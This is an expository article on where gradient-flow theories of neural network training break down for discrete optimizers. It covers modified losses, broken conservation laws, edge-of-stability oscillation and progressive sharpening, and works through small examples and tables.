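# Where continuous-time theories of training dynamics break down for discrete optimizers

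## Gradient descent and its continuous-time idealization

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The basic method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Many theories of what networks learn instead analyze gradient flow, the smooth curve that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink to zero. The training runs behind working AI systems take steps of finite size, estimate each step from a small random sample of the data, and usually rescale it with an optimizer such as Adam or Muon. Whether a conclusion about gradient flow holds for a real run depends on how far these differences move the weights off the curve, and on what the conclusion is about.

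### The update rule

Write w for the list of all the weights. The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, usually an average of the errors on each one. The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent (GD) goes the opposite way:

w(next) = w − η∇L(w)

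The learning rate η multiplies the gradient to give the step. Computing the full gradient requires a pass over the whole training set, which takes a lot of compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same rule to an estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes computing this estimate from one example or from a minibatch, a small random batch of examples. With random sampling, the estimate equals the full gradient on average but differs from it on nearly every step.

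The slopes at a point do not determine how far it is safe to move, because they change along the way. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records how each slope changes as each weight moves. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along them. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most.

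### Gradient flow

Gradient flow is the differential equation

dw/ds = −∇L(w)

where s is continuous time, and step number k of GD corresponds to s = kη. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the flow and work back: GD is Euler's method, the most basic numerical recipe for solving a differential equation, applied to gradient flow. The derivation takes one line. A first-order Taylor expansion of the exact solution gives w(s + η) ≈ w(s) + η·dw/ds = w(s) − η∇L(w(s)), and the right-hand side is a GD step. The expansion leaves out the bending of the curve during the step. GD fixes its direction at the start of the step and goes straight, while the flow turns continuously.

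The gradient flow equation does not include the learning rate η. The companion site to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025) adds it, writing dw/dt = −η∇L(w), so that one unit of time corresponds to one step of gradient descent. This makes it easier to compare the flow with gradient descent step by step, but the weights follow the same curve in either version, and η only sets how fast they move along it.

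Theorists mostly choose the flow because the mathematics is easier. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), a study of transformers and residual networks, uses it "to facilitate mathematical analysis". The existence of solutions is rarely a problem. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that each set of starting weights has exactly one trajectory, defined for all time, provided that the loss has a lower bound and its gradient does not change too abruptly. Smooth networks meet this condition. Theorists also use the flow beyond toy models. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, models the training of multi-layer transformers with gradient-flow equations on sampled batches, in a regime where the network behaves almost linearly in its weights.

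Four predictions of the flow recur in this literature.

Gradient flow never increases the loss, because the chain rule gives dL/ds = ∇L · dw/ds = −‖∇L‖² ≤ 0. Zhao notes that the discrete version needs extra conditions on the step size η. By the standard bound, if no curvature exceeds B, one GD step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηB/2)‖∇L‖², which guarantees a decrease only while η is below 2/B.

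A conservation law of gradient flow is a function of the weights that keeps its initial value along every trajectory, whatever the training data. Nguyen and Montúfar's test for a smooth function h is that its gradient must be perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on every possible example. Their smallest matrix example, a linear network made of two 2×2 matrices (eight weights), has three independent conserved quantities. Conservation laws are related to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unaltered, but the two do not correspond one to one. The same network has four independent one-parameter symmetries, and the fourth, a rotation, adds no new conservation law. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists similar quantities for attention and normalization layers, and adds that SGD breaks their conservation weakly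 and predictably.

Small initial weights give staged learning, in which a network picks up some components of a task well before others.

The flow also selects particular solutions. A linear model with more weights than examples can usually fit the data in infinitely many ways, and the flow started from zero converges to the fit with the smallest norm. In classification, when a linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights under the usual logistic loss grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one whose boundary has the widest margin to the nearest examples. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) uses this result to work out what a transformer learns when it reasons in continuous vectors instead of words.

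None of these predictions depends on the learning rate, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to ideal limits, and that the finite corrections typically worsen performance while saving data, time, memory and compute. They present the hypothesis as unproven, and also report that learning rate and batch size change the path of training, which affects how well the finished network generalizes and how far it can be compressed. Hofmann's *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) treats GD from the outset as an iterated map and shows in a series of small models that the learning rate helps determine which solutions training can settle on. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Simon and colleagues would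 count the hypothesis as refuted only if finite corrections brought a general benefit that nothing else could supply. A learning-rate effect that an extra term in the flow can reproduce would therefore not refute it.

### One weight and one curvature

The simplest loss on which GD and the flow disagree is the parabola L(x) = ½Sx², with a single weight x and its minimum at zero. The gradient is Sx, and the curvature is S everywhere. A GD step takes x to x − ηSx, which multiplies the weight by 1 − ηS. Over a time η, the flow multiplies it by exp(−ηS), so both factors depend only on the product ηS.

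| ηS | Flow, factor per step | GD, factor per step | Course of GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.9 | slides toward the minimum |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | lands on the minimum in one step |
| 1.9 | 0.15 | −0.9 | jumps across the minimum each step, slowly closing in |
| 2.1 | 0.12 | −1.1 | jumps across each step, moving farther away |

In the first row, the flow approximates GD well. By the third, it gets both the speed and the direction wrong. After ten steps at ηS = 1.9, GD is still about 35% of its initial distance from the minimum, while the flow is at less than six billionths of that distance. Raising the curvature always makes the flow converge faster, but GD slows down once ηS passes 1 and diverges once ηS passes 2 (S > 2/η).

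The deeper problem is that gradient flow cannot reproduce the minus signs. An exponential is always positive, so x never crosses the minimum under the flow. The same holds for any smooth loss in one dimension. Staying at the minimum is itself a solution of the equation, and solutions are unique, so no other trajectory can reach the minimum in finite time. The flow therefore cannot cross the minimum or oscillate.

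With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into separate parabolas, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, all sharing one learning rate. Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 1 and η is 0.019. Along the steep direction, each GD step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.9, while the flow multiplies it by 0.15 over the same time. Along the shallow direction, both factors round to 0.981. So the flow can be badly wrong about a few steep directions and accurate about all the others, and a theory that concerns only the shallow ones might lose little by using it. Real losses are not quadratic, and their directions interact, so networks whose sharpness passes 2/η typically oscillate without diverging.

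### A network with two weights

A parabola with positive curvature has a single minimum, so it cannot show how training chooses among several. The smallest network that can has two weights. It multiplies its input by b and then by a, and its only training example asks it to turn 1 into 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The residual r = ab − 1 is the amount by which the output misses its target. The gradient has components rb and ra, so a GD step simultaneously replaces a with a − ηrb and b with b − ηra.

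Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and together these pairs form a hyperbola. At such a point the Hessian has the rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0 along the hyperbola and a² + b² across it, so the sharpness of the minimum is a² + b². Sharpness is lowest, at 2, where the weights are equal (a = b = 1 or a = b = −1), and is about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. It has no upper limit, and the same is true for any loss that depends on the product of two weights and has a curved minimum (*Product-Stability*, 2026). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) extends the analysis to longer chains of factors, where the balanced minimum is again the flattest.

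All these minima represent the same function, and the starting point determines which one the flow reaches. Under the flow, a² and b² both change at the rate −2rab, so their difference stays fixed. A trajectory that starts at a = 2, b = 1 has a² − b² = 3, so it ends where a² − b² = 3 and ab = 1. This point is near a = 1.82, b = 0.55, and its sharpness is 3.61.

From the same start, GD with η = 0.3 steps to (1.7, 0.4), then to about (1.74, 0.56), and settles near a = 1.74, b = 0.57, where the sharpness is 3.36. This minimum is slightly flatter than the one the flow reaches. Hofmann shows that each GD step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r², so any step with a nonzero residual changes a quantity that the flow conserves. Here the first step reduces it from 3 to 2.73, and later steps reduce it to about 2.70. Instability does not cause this difference, since the sharpness stays below 2/η ≈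 6.7 throughout the run.

### Path, endpoint and behavior

A theory of training can be right or wrong about three separate things: the path, the endpoint, and the behavior. The path is the sequence of weights that training passes through, along with the functions the network computes with those weights. The endpoint is the set of weights where training stops. The behavior is what the trained network does, especially on inputs outside its training data.

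In the two-weight run, the network's output on the training example falls smoothly from 2 toward 1 under the flow, while under GD it overshoots to 0.68 after one step, then returns to 0.98 and 1.00. The final weights also differ slightly, but both trained networks return any input unchanged, so the flow predicts the trained network's behavior exactly.

In a linear model with more weights than examples, GD and gradient flow can take quite different paths from zero and still reach the same minimum-norm fit. Both change the weights only by adding weighted sums of the training inputs, so the weights always remain such a sum, and only one exact fit has that form. This holds for any learning rate small enough for GD to converge. Larger nonlinear networks, however, often have many zero-loss solutions that compute different functions away from the training data, and Zhao stresses that which one training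 reaches may depend strongly on initialization, step size and noise. For these networks, a small error in predicting the endpoint could lead to a wrong prediction of how the trained network behaves.

The training path itself matters when we want to know what a network learns first, or when training stops before the loss stops falling. It can also help predict properties of the finished model. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that partly trained checkpoints of a language model are better predictors of what it will finally memorize than smaller models trained to completion.

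Claims about how an AI system will behave often concern situations that nobody has been able to test, so they rely on some account of what training tends to produce. Biderman and colleagues argue that predicting safety-relevant behavior requires a theory of the training process, because studying only the finished model doesn't show why the behavior developed. Many of the accounts that mathematicians can solve describe gradient flow, so inaccuracies in gradient flow as a description of training can lead to wrong predictions about the system.

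## The error of small steps

When η times the sharpness is well below 2, gradient descent is stable in every direction and stays near the gradient-flow curve. Each step introduces a small error, which always has the same size and direction at a given point in weight space. Theorists can therefore include it in the differential equation as an extra term.

### Backward error analysis

An ordinary error analysis measures how far a numerical method lands from the exact solution of its equation. Backward error analysis looks for a different equation, one whose exact solution passes through the points that the method produces. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied this idea to GD. Start with gradient flow plus an unknown correction f:

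dw/ds = −∇L(w) + ηf(w)

Follow this equation for a time η, the length of one GD step. A second-order Taylor expansion needs the velocity, which is the right-hand side above, and the acceleration. To leading order the acceleration is H∇L, where H is the Hessian, because the slopes change at that rate as the weights move. The result is

w(η) = w − η∇L + η²(f + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³

A GD step is w − η∇L, so the bracket has to vanish, which gives f = −½H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected equation is therefore a gradient flow too, but on the modified loss

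L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

After one step, gradient descent differs from the original flow by order η² and from the modified flow by order η³. The modified flow is derived by matching a single step, but *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) shows that the same equation also works over many steps.

Barrett and Dherin call the effect of the extra term implicit gradient regularization, because it steers training toward regions with small gradients without being part of the original loss. The term vanishes wherever the gradient does, so local minima of L remain local minima of the modified loss, and the correction does not help GD escape a bad one. It can still change which minimum the path reaches when there are many. In the two-weight network, ‖∇L‖² is (a² + b²)r², so the modified loss is L multiplied by 1 + η(a² + b²)/2. The second factor favors smaller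 weights and therefore flatter minima, since a² + b² is the sharpness at a minimum, but this effect fades as L approaches zero.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a counterpart for SGD that shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch, meaning one pass through the training set. They split the data into m batches and average the weights at the end of an epoch over every possible order of the batches. This average follows the flow of

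L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖²

where L_k is the loss on batch k. The sum contains the GD penalty plus a second penalty on how much the batch gradients disagree with one another. A minimum of L at which the batches still disagree may therefore not be a minimum of the modified loss. The result concerns the average run, not individual ones, and it needs mη to be small, not just η. With 1,000 batches per epoch that is a thousand times more restrictive, and Smith and colleagues themselves call the approximation extreme. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) carries out a similar analysis for Adam and RMSProp.

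### The correction on a parabola

For L(x) = ½Sx², the squared gradient is S²x², so the modified loss is also a parabola, with curvature S(1 + ηS/2). Over one step, the modified flow multiplies x by exp(−ηS − (ηS)²/2).

| ηS | GD, factor per step | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.150 | 0.025 |

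At ηS = 0.1, the correction removes about 93% of the error per step. After 50 steps, x is 31% too large under gradient flow and 2% too large under the modified flow. At ηS = 1, GD reaches the minimum in one step, while the modified flow still has 22% of the distance to go. In the last row, the correction makes the flow's speed match GD less well, because GD barely shrinks x and the modified flow shrinks it faster than gradient flow does.

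On a parabola, adding further terms helps only up to half the curvature at which GD becomes unstable. To reproduce GD exactly, the exponent would have to be ln(1 − ηS), which expands to −ηS − (ηS)²/2 − (ηS)³/3 and so on. Gradient flow gives the first term, and the modified loss adds the second. The series diverges at ηS = 1, and above 1 the factor 1 − ηS is negative, which no real exponent can produce.

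For general losses, Barrett and Dherin cite a standard theorem under which the modified flow is a good approximation when the learning rate is below CR/M. M is the largest gradient within a distance R of the starting weights, and C is a constant that depends only on the numerical method. They did not calculate this limit for a real network, but judged from their experiments that the valid range overlaps substantially with the learning rates people use.

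### How the error builds up along a path

An error made early in training can grow or shrink later. Where the loss curves upward, two nearby trajectories of the flow converge, and where it curves downward they separate. Elkabetz and Cohen turn this into a bound. If GD and the flow start from the same weights, the distance between them at time t is at most

ηβγ ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ᵤᵗ m(v) dv) du

Here β is the largest curvature near the path and γ the largest gradient, so ηβγ limits the rate at which new error enters. The function m(v) is minus the smallest Hessian eigenvalue near the path at time v, and the exponential tracks how much an error made at time u has grown by time t. (Elkabetz and Cohen state the result as a cap on η that keeps the distance below a chosen tolerance, and "near" means within that tolerance.)

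The sign of m, the smallest curvature, matters most. If every curvature is positive and bounded away from zero, old errors shrink and one learning rate works however long training runs. If the smallest curvature is zero, errors persist and the permitted learning rate falls as 1/t. If it is negative, the permitted rate can fall exponentially with t, and Elkabetz and Cohen construct a loss on which it does. On the parabola with ηS = 0.1, the bound allows a gap of about a tenth of the starting distance, but the true gap peaks at about 2% of that distance and then shrinks.

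Neural networks could easily have strongly negative curvature. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that in linear networks with three or more layers, the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue can be arbitrarily negative at some weights. Along flow trajectories that start near zero, however, it is only moderately negative and approaches zero or above as training converges. This is because a conservation law keeps the layers' weights balanced in size along the flow, which rules out the lopsided weights that produce strongly negative curvature. Their curvature analysis covers fully connected and convolutional networks with linear, ReLU or leaky-ReLU units (a ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero).

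The full guarantee that GD follows the flow closely enough to reach a global minimum is much narrower. It applies only to deep linear networks with a single output, squared loss, inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated, and a small, balanced starting point. For three layers, the formula in the theorem requires a learning rate below 10⁻¹⁹.

In practice, the agreement extends much further. Elkabetz and Cohen trained three-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with η = 0.001, then repeated the runs with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. The distance between the runs stayed small compared with how far they had traveled from the start. But at η = 0.001, GD becomes unstable only at a sharpness of 2,000, so these experiments provide little evidence about training near the stability limit.

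### Canceling the error to higher orders

*Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (Miyagawa, 2022) extends the correction to every order in η. It adds a "counter term" to gradient flow, a power series in η whose first term is the gradient penalty from the modified loss. Later terms contain progressively higher derivatives of the loss. On a parabola, the corrected flow reproduces the logarithm series above, which stops converging when ηS reaches 1.

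Miyagawa also derives the size of the error that the counter term removes. To leading order, each step adds ½η²H∇L to the gap between the flow and GD, so the gap grows fastest where the loss is steep and sharply curved. In a small network trained on MNIST with η = 0.01, most of the gap arose in the first 100 steps, and it stayed within about 1% of the size of the weights. The formula predicted the measured gap well in that network, but it adds up the contributions from each step without accounting for their later growth or decay. On the parabola with ηS = 0.1, it gives a final gap of 5% of the starting distance from the minimum, although the true final gap is zero.

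The paper's closest numerical match is for weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Some combinations of weights change only through this shrinkage, because the loss does not depend on them. With η = 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, gradient flow predicts a decay rate of 0.001 per step, the corrected equation predicts 0.0010005, and the measured rate for GD was 0.0010005003. This is an easy test, though, because each such combination behaves like the earlier parabola with ηS = 0.001.

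The experiments use only the first-order counter term, because the next one needs third derivatives of the loss and a lot of memory. They also cover only full-batch GD, without momentum or adaptive step sizes. When Miyagawa raised the learning rate to 0.1, the discretization error blew up for both gradient flow and the corrected equation.

### Broken conservation laws

Any movement in a quantity that gradient flow conserves is a direct measurement of what the flow leaves out. In the two-weight network, squaring the updated weights and subtracting gives

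(a − ηrb)² − (b − ηra)² = a² − b² − 2ηrab + 2ηrab + η²r²b² − η²r²a²

The terms proportional to η cancel, and the η² terms leave Hofmann's factor of 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1. The modified flow multiplies a² − b² by nearly the same factor, exp(−η²r²), over one step at fixed r.

The table shows how much of a² − b² disappears over a full run that starts at a = 2, b = 1, where the sharpness is 5.85.

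| η | ηS at the start | Lost under GD | Lost under the modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 9.8% | 1.9% |

The amount lost per step is proportional to η², but the number of steps grows as 1/η, so for small η the total is roughly proportional to η. By η = 0.3 the modified flow misses most of the change, although the run is still stable. The change is also permanent, because curvature corrects errors that move the weights off the hyperbola of solutions but not errors that move them along it.

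The same algebra works for larger networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of neighboring layers' weights, and each GD step changes it by η² times the difference between the squared norms of their gradients. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, adds up these changes over training and finds that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the total drift is again roughly proportional to η, with an exponent close to 1.

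Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out what happens to three families of conservation laws in standard architectures.

Adding the same constant to all the weights that feed one input into a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, does not change the output. The gradients of those weights therefore add to zero, so gradient flow and GD both conserve the sum of the weights unless weight decay is used.

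Multiplying the weights just before a batch normalization layer by a positive constant also leaves the output unchanged, because the layer rescales its inputs. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to these weights, so gradient flow changes their direction but not their length. Each gradient descent step is a finite move in that perpendicular direction, so by Pythagoras' theorem it adds η²‖g‖² to their squared length, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient for these weights.

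Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the network's output. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors, and finite steps change this difference in the same way as in the two-weight network.

When training combines batch normalization with weight decay, the tiny errors from individual steps can add up to a large difference in the long run. Under the flow, decay shrinks the weights toward zero, but under GD the outward push from finite steps eventually balances the decay, and the weights settle at a positive length. Miyagawa shows that the first-order counter term recovers this balance, in which each step rotates the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, where λ is the decay strength. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is about a quarter of a degree.

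Kunin and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16, an image-recognition network, trained for 100 epochs on the Tiny ImageNet photo collection with η = 0.1 and batches of 256. The formulas matched the measured quantities almost perfectly, and in the version with batch normalization they describe 12,751 separate combinations of weights. However, only the softmax formula fully predicts its quantity in advance. The other two require the gradient sizes throughout the run, so using them means first training the network or predicting its gradients by other means.

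When GD oscillates, a² − b² can change much more. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied the two-weight model in that regime and found changes in a² − b² comparable to its starting value. The oscillations push the two weights toward equal size, and the push stops when the oscillations do, usually before the weights are equal.

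### Where most of the discrepancy arises

The modified loss at first seemed to explain why larger learning rates often produce networks that do better on new data. Barrett and Dherin found that larger rates led to smaller gradients and higher test accuracy in image classifiers. As a control, they added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly, and test accuracy rose. Smith and colleagues report a similar gain for SGD with a small learning rate.

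*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* points out that this control has a problem because an explicit penalty also lowers the curvature at which GD becomes unstable. In one of the paper's experiments, with η = 0.01 and a penalty chosen to imitate η = 0.04, the sharpness leveled off at about 78 instead of the usual 2/η = 200. The better accuracy could therefore come from the stronger limit on curvature rather than the gradient penalty itself.

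The same paper compares the trajectories of GD, gradient flow and the modified flow from the same weights, in a convolutional network trained on a small set of photographs with η = 0.01. While the sharpness was below 200, gradient flow was a good approximation to GD and the modified flow was slightly better. Once GD reached the edge of stability and began to oscillate, both flows moved steadily away from GD's trajectory. Most of the gap between GD and gradient flow arose in this phase, because the oscillations lower the curvature, an effect the gradient penalty does not capture.

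## Oscillation when curvature exceeds the stability limit

On a parabola, gradient descent diverges once the curvature passes 2/η. Neural networks routinely reach this limit during training, but they usually do not diverge. Instead, the weights jump back and forth across a steep valley in the loss, and this jumping lowers the curvature until it is back near the limit. Gradient flow cannot jump across a valley, so it continues into regions of high curvature that gradient descent stays out of.

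### One training run

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* tracks a vision transformer as it learns part of CIFAR-10, a standard image classification dataset. Training uses full-batch GD (every step uses all the training examples) and squared loss. With η = 0.01, the stability limit 2/η is 200.

For roughly the first 2,900 steps the sharpness climbs toward 200. Researchers call this climb progressive sharpening.

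The sharpness then crosses 200, and the weights start to oscillate along the top Hessian eigenvector, the direction in which the loss curves most steeply. As on a parabola that is too steep for the learning rate, each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, slightly farther from the bottom. The oscillation is at first too small to affect the loss noticeably, but it grows exponentially and soon raises the loss.

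If the loss were quadratic, the oscillation would keep growing. In the network, the sharpness suddenly drops below the stability limit of 200. Each jump is then shorter than the one before, so the oscillation dies down and the loss falls again. Then the sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats. Plotted over time, the sharpness traces a sawtooth around 200, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but declines in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability.

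From about step 3,600, a second Hessian eigenvalue also reaches 200, and the weights oscillate in two directions at once.

### How common the pattern is

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, established the pattern across many networks. Their main experiments used eleven architectures, both fully connected and convolutional, with several activation functions. They trained each network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, once with squared loss and once with cross-entropy. For each network and loss, they first computed the gradient-flow path with a more accurate numerical method than Euler's to find its maximum sharpness. They then ran GD at learning rates whose limits 2/η were evenly spaced between the initial sharpness and that maximum. The sharpness rose until it was close to 2/η and then leveled off, usually just above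 it. They found the same behavior in a small language-modeling transformer and in deep linear networks.

"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" (Cohen et al., 2021) also reports the distance in weight space between gradient descent and gradient flow. In networks with smooth activation functions, this distance was nearly zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then began to grow immediately. In these networks, discretization therefore caused much less error before instability than after it. Some ReLU networks, the language-modeling transformer and the deep linear network did not follow the flow closely even when the sharpness was below 2/η.

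The learning rates in these experiments were chosen to reach the limit, so the results can't show that ordinary training reaches it. A VGG image classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10 provides better evidence. Under gradient flow, its sharpness rises from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so GD would need a learning rate below about 0.0009 to remain stable throughout. Training at that rate would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 it took at η = 0.16. Lowering η as the sharpness rises doesn't make stable training practical either. In one test, resetting η to 1/sharpness at every step did worse than fixing it at 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

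In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network at the edge of stability with a sharpness limit of 200, then cut the learning rate so that the limit became 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit. So training still tends to increase sharpness at the edge of stability, but something about the larger steps prevents the increase.

Sharpness may rise so little in wide or shallow networks, or in networks trained on small or easy datasets, that a stable learning rate is practical. With cross-entropy, sharpness also tends to drop late in training, because the loss is nearly flat once the network classifies most examples confidently.

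### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the drop in sharpness by expanding the loss to third order. Let w̄ be the point around which the weights oscillate, u the top Hessian eigenvector (with length 1), and x the current displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

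where the gradient ∇L, the sharpness S and its gradient ∇S on the right are all taken at w̄. The term xSu points along the oscillation and sends the weights back across the valley. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. In general it is ½x² times the gradient of the curvature along u. Because u is already the direction of greatest curvature, turning it very slightly has almost no effect on that curvature, so the gradient of the curvature along u is also the gradient of the sharpness. (This requires the largest eigenvalue to be unique.)

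Near the stability limit, x changes sign at every step but keeps nearly the same size. Over two steps, xSu therefore averages to about zero, while x² is the same on both sides of the valley:

average gradient ≈ ∇L + ½x²∇S

GD moves against this gradient, so it also performs gradient descent on the sharpness, with an effective learning rate of ½ηx². This rate is quadratic in x, so an oscillation ten times larger reduces the sharpness a hundred times faster, which is why the sharpness falls so abruptly.

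A second-order expansion of the loss leaves out this effect because it treats the Hessian as constant, which makes ∇S zero. It correctly predicts that the oscillation will start but wrongly predicts that it will grow forever. Cohen and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's loss with its quadratic approximation partway through training. Before training reached the edge of stability, GD behaved almost identically on the two losses. At the edge, it quickly diverged on the quadratic approximation but continued to make progress on the real loss.

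A loss with two weights, x and c, is enough to produce the whole cycle:

L(x, c) = ½cx² − αc

Here c is the curvature in the x direction, and the positive constant α makes the loss fall as c rises, which imitates progressive sharpening. One GD step gives

x(next) = (1 − ηc)x

c(next) = c + η(α − ½x²)

While x is small, c rises by about ηα per step. Once |x| exceeds √(2α), c falls. The table uses η = 0.01 and α = 200, and starts at the stability limit with x = 1. With α this large, the cycle takes only a few dozen steps.

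| Step | Curvature c under GD | Size of x under GD | Curvature c under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 10 | 220 | 2.3 | 220 |
| 19 | 235 | 21 | 238 |
| 24 | 199 | 75 | 248 |
| 28 | 133 | 8.8 | 256 |
| 30 | 137 | 1.0 | 260 |

Under gradient descent, the curvature peaks at step 19, just as |x| passes √400 = 20. By step 30 the oscillation is back to its original size and the curvature is rising again. Under gradient flow, x decays smoothly to zero and the curvature rises by 2 per step indefinitely.

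For a general loss near the limit, Damian and colleagues derive almost the same pair of equations. In their version, −∇L·∇S replaces α and measures how strongly moving downhill on the loss raises the sharpness, and the x² term gains a factor of ‖∇S‖². They note that a smoothed version of these equations is equivalent to a standard predator-prey model, with the oscillation as predator and sharpness as prey. The oscillation grows when sharpness is high and then reduces it.

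Damian and colleagues tested a more detailed version on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. It predicted the loss and sharpness accurately. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled near its predicted steady size, √(2α)/‖∇S‖, with the sharpness close to 2/η.

They also prove that, for a limited number of steps, GD stays near the path of gradient descent constrained to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The constraint blocks only a couple of directions, so training can still make progress in the others, which explains how the loss can keep falling in the long run. In the experiments, GD remained close to this constrained path while its distance from gradient flow grew steadily. The central flow expresses the same idea as a differential equation.

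The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the stability limit and that the sharpness would keep rising if nothing restrained it. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, the oscillations affect one another and the motion can become chaotic.

### Why sharpness rises in the first place

That last assumption is the biggest gap in the explanation. In *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, a talk on this work, Cohen (2026) argues that self-stabilization is a generic behavior of gradient descent, while progressive sharpening is the "signature property" of deep learning. The derivation above supports the claim about self-stabilization, since it uses only a Taylor expansion and nothing specific to neural networks.

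Small models suggest why sharpness rises. In a two-weight network with loss ½(ab − T)², where T is the target output, the sharpness is about T when both weights are close to zero and 2T at the balanced solution, a = b = √T. The weights have to grow to produce a larger output, and when one weight is larger, the output responds more strongly to a change in the other.

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, developed this idea in linear networks with one neuron per layer. They define the difficulty Q of a dataset as the squared norm of the smallest linear model that fits it exactly. For a network with D layers whose weights are balanced in size, gradient flow ends at a sharpness of roughly

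(σ²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

where N is the number of examples and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. On CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, raising N from 100 to 1,000 increases the average Q from 0.22 to 44, and the predicted sharpness for two layers from 365 to 5,243. This matches the earlier finding that larger datasets cause more sharpening. When Q is above 1, the formula also predicts more sharpening in deeper networks.

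In wider networks, the formula still ranked runs well by final sharpness but did not get the absolute values right. Across random subsets of the data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the final sharpness of a five-layer linear network and 0.81 with that of a four-layer tanh network. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues had found less sharpening in wider networks trained with cross-entropy, but Yoo and colleagues did not clearly reproduce this trend with squared loss.

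*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) also suggests that sharpening comes from the network and its task. It connects the sharpness of shallow linear networks to the size of their weights, which first shrink as the outputs line up with the labels and then grow. This would explain the brief drop in sharpness that often comes before the rise.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, all SGD or variants with different forms of momentum, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. After they rescaled the learning rates to account for momentum, the sharpness followed nearly the same curve for every optimizer until training approached the edge of stability. The curve's shape differed between a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Sharpening was not universal, since at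 low learning rates the sharpness was still below its initial value after 200,000 steps.

Researchers have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in some simple networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026), for example, proves that the sharpness of a very small classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/η, but only for large learning rates and a narrow range of starting weights. Simon and colleagues note that deep linear networks also provably sharpen, and that no one has yet explained sharpening quantitatively in realistic nonlinear networks.

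Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a different approach and asks why the curvature should end up at 2/η at all. If d is the change in the weights over one step, and r is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, then the loss changes by exactly

−½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

Adding this up over a run gives

Σ‖d‖²(2/η − r) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

The loss can only fall by a finite amount. So if the loss does not diverge and the sum of the squared step lengths ‖d‖² grows without limit, the average of r weighted by ‖d‖² must approach 2/η. Litman observed this convergence in experiments at four learning rates.

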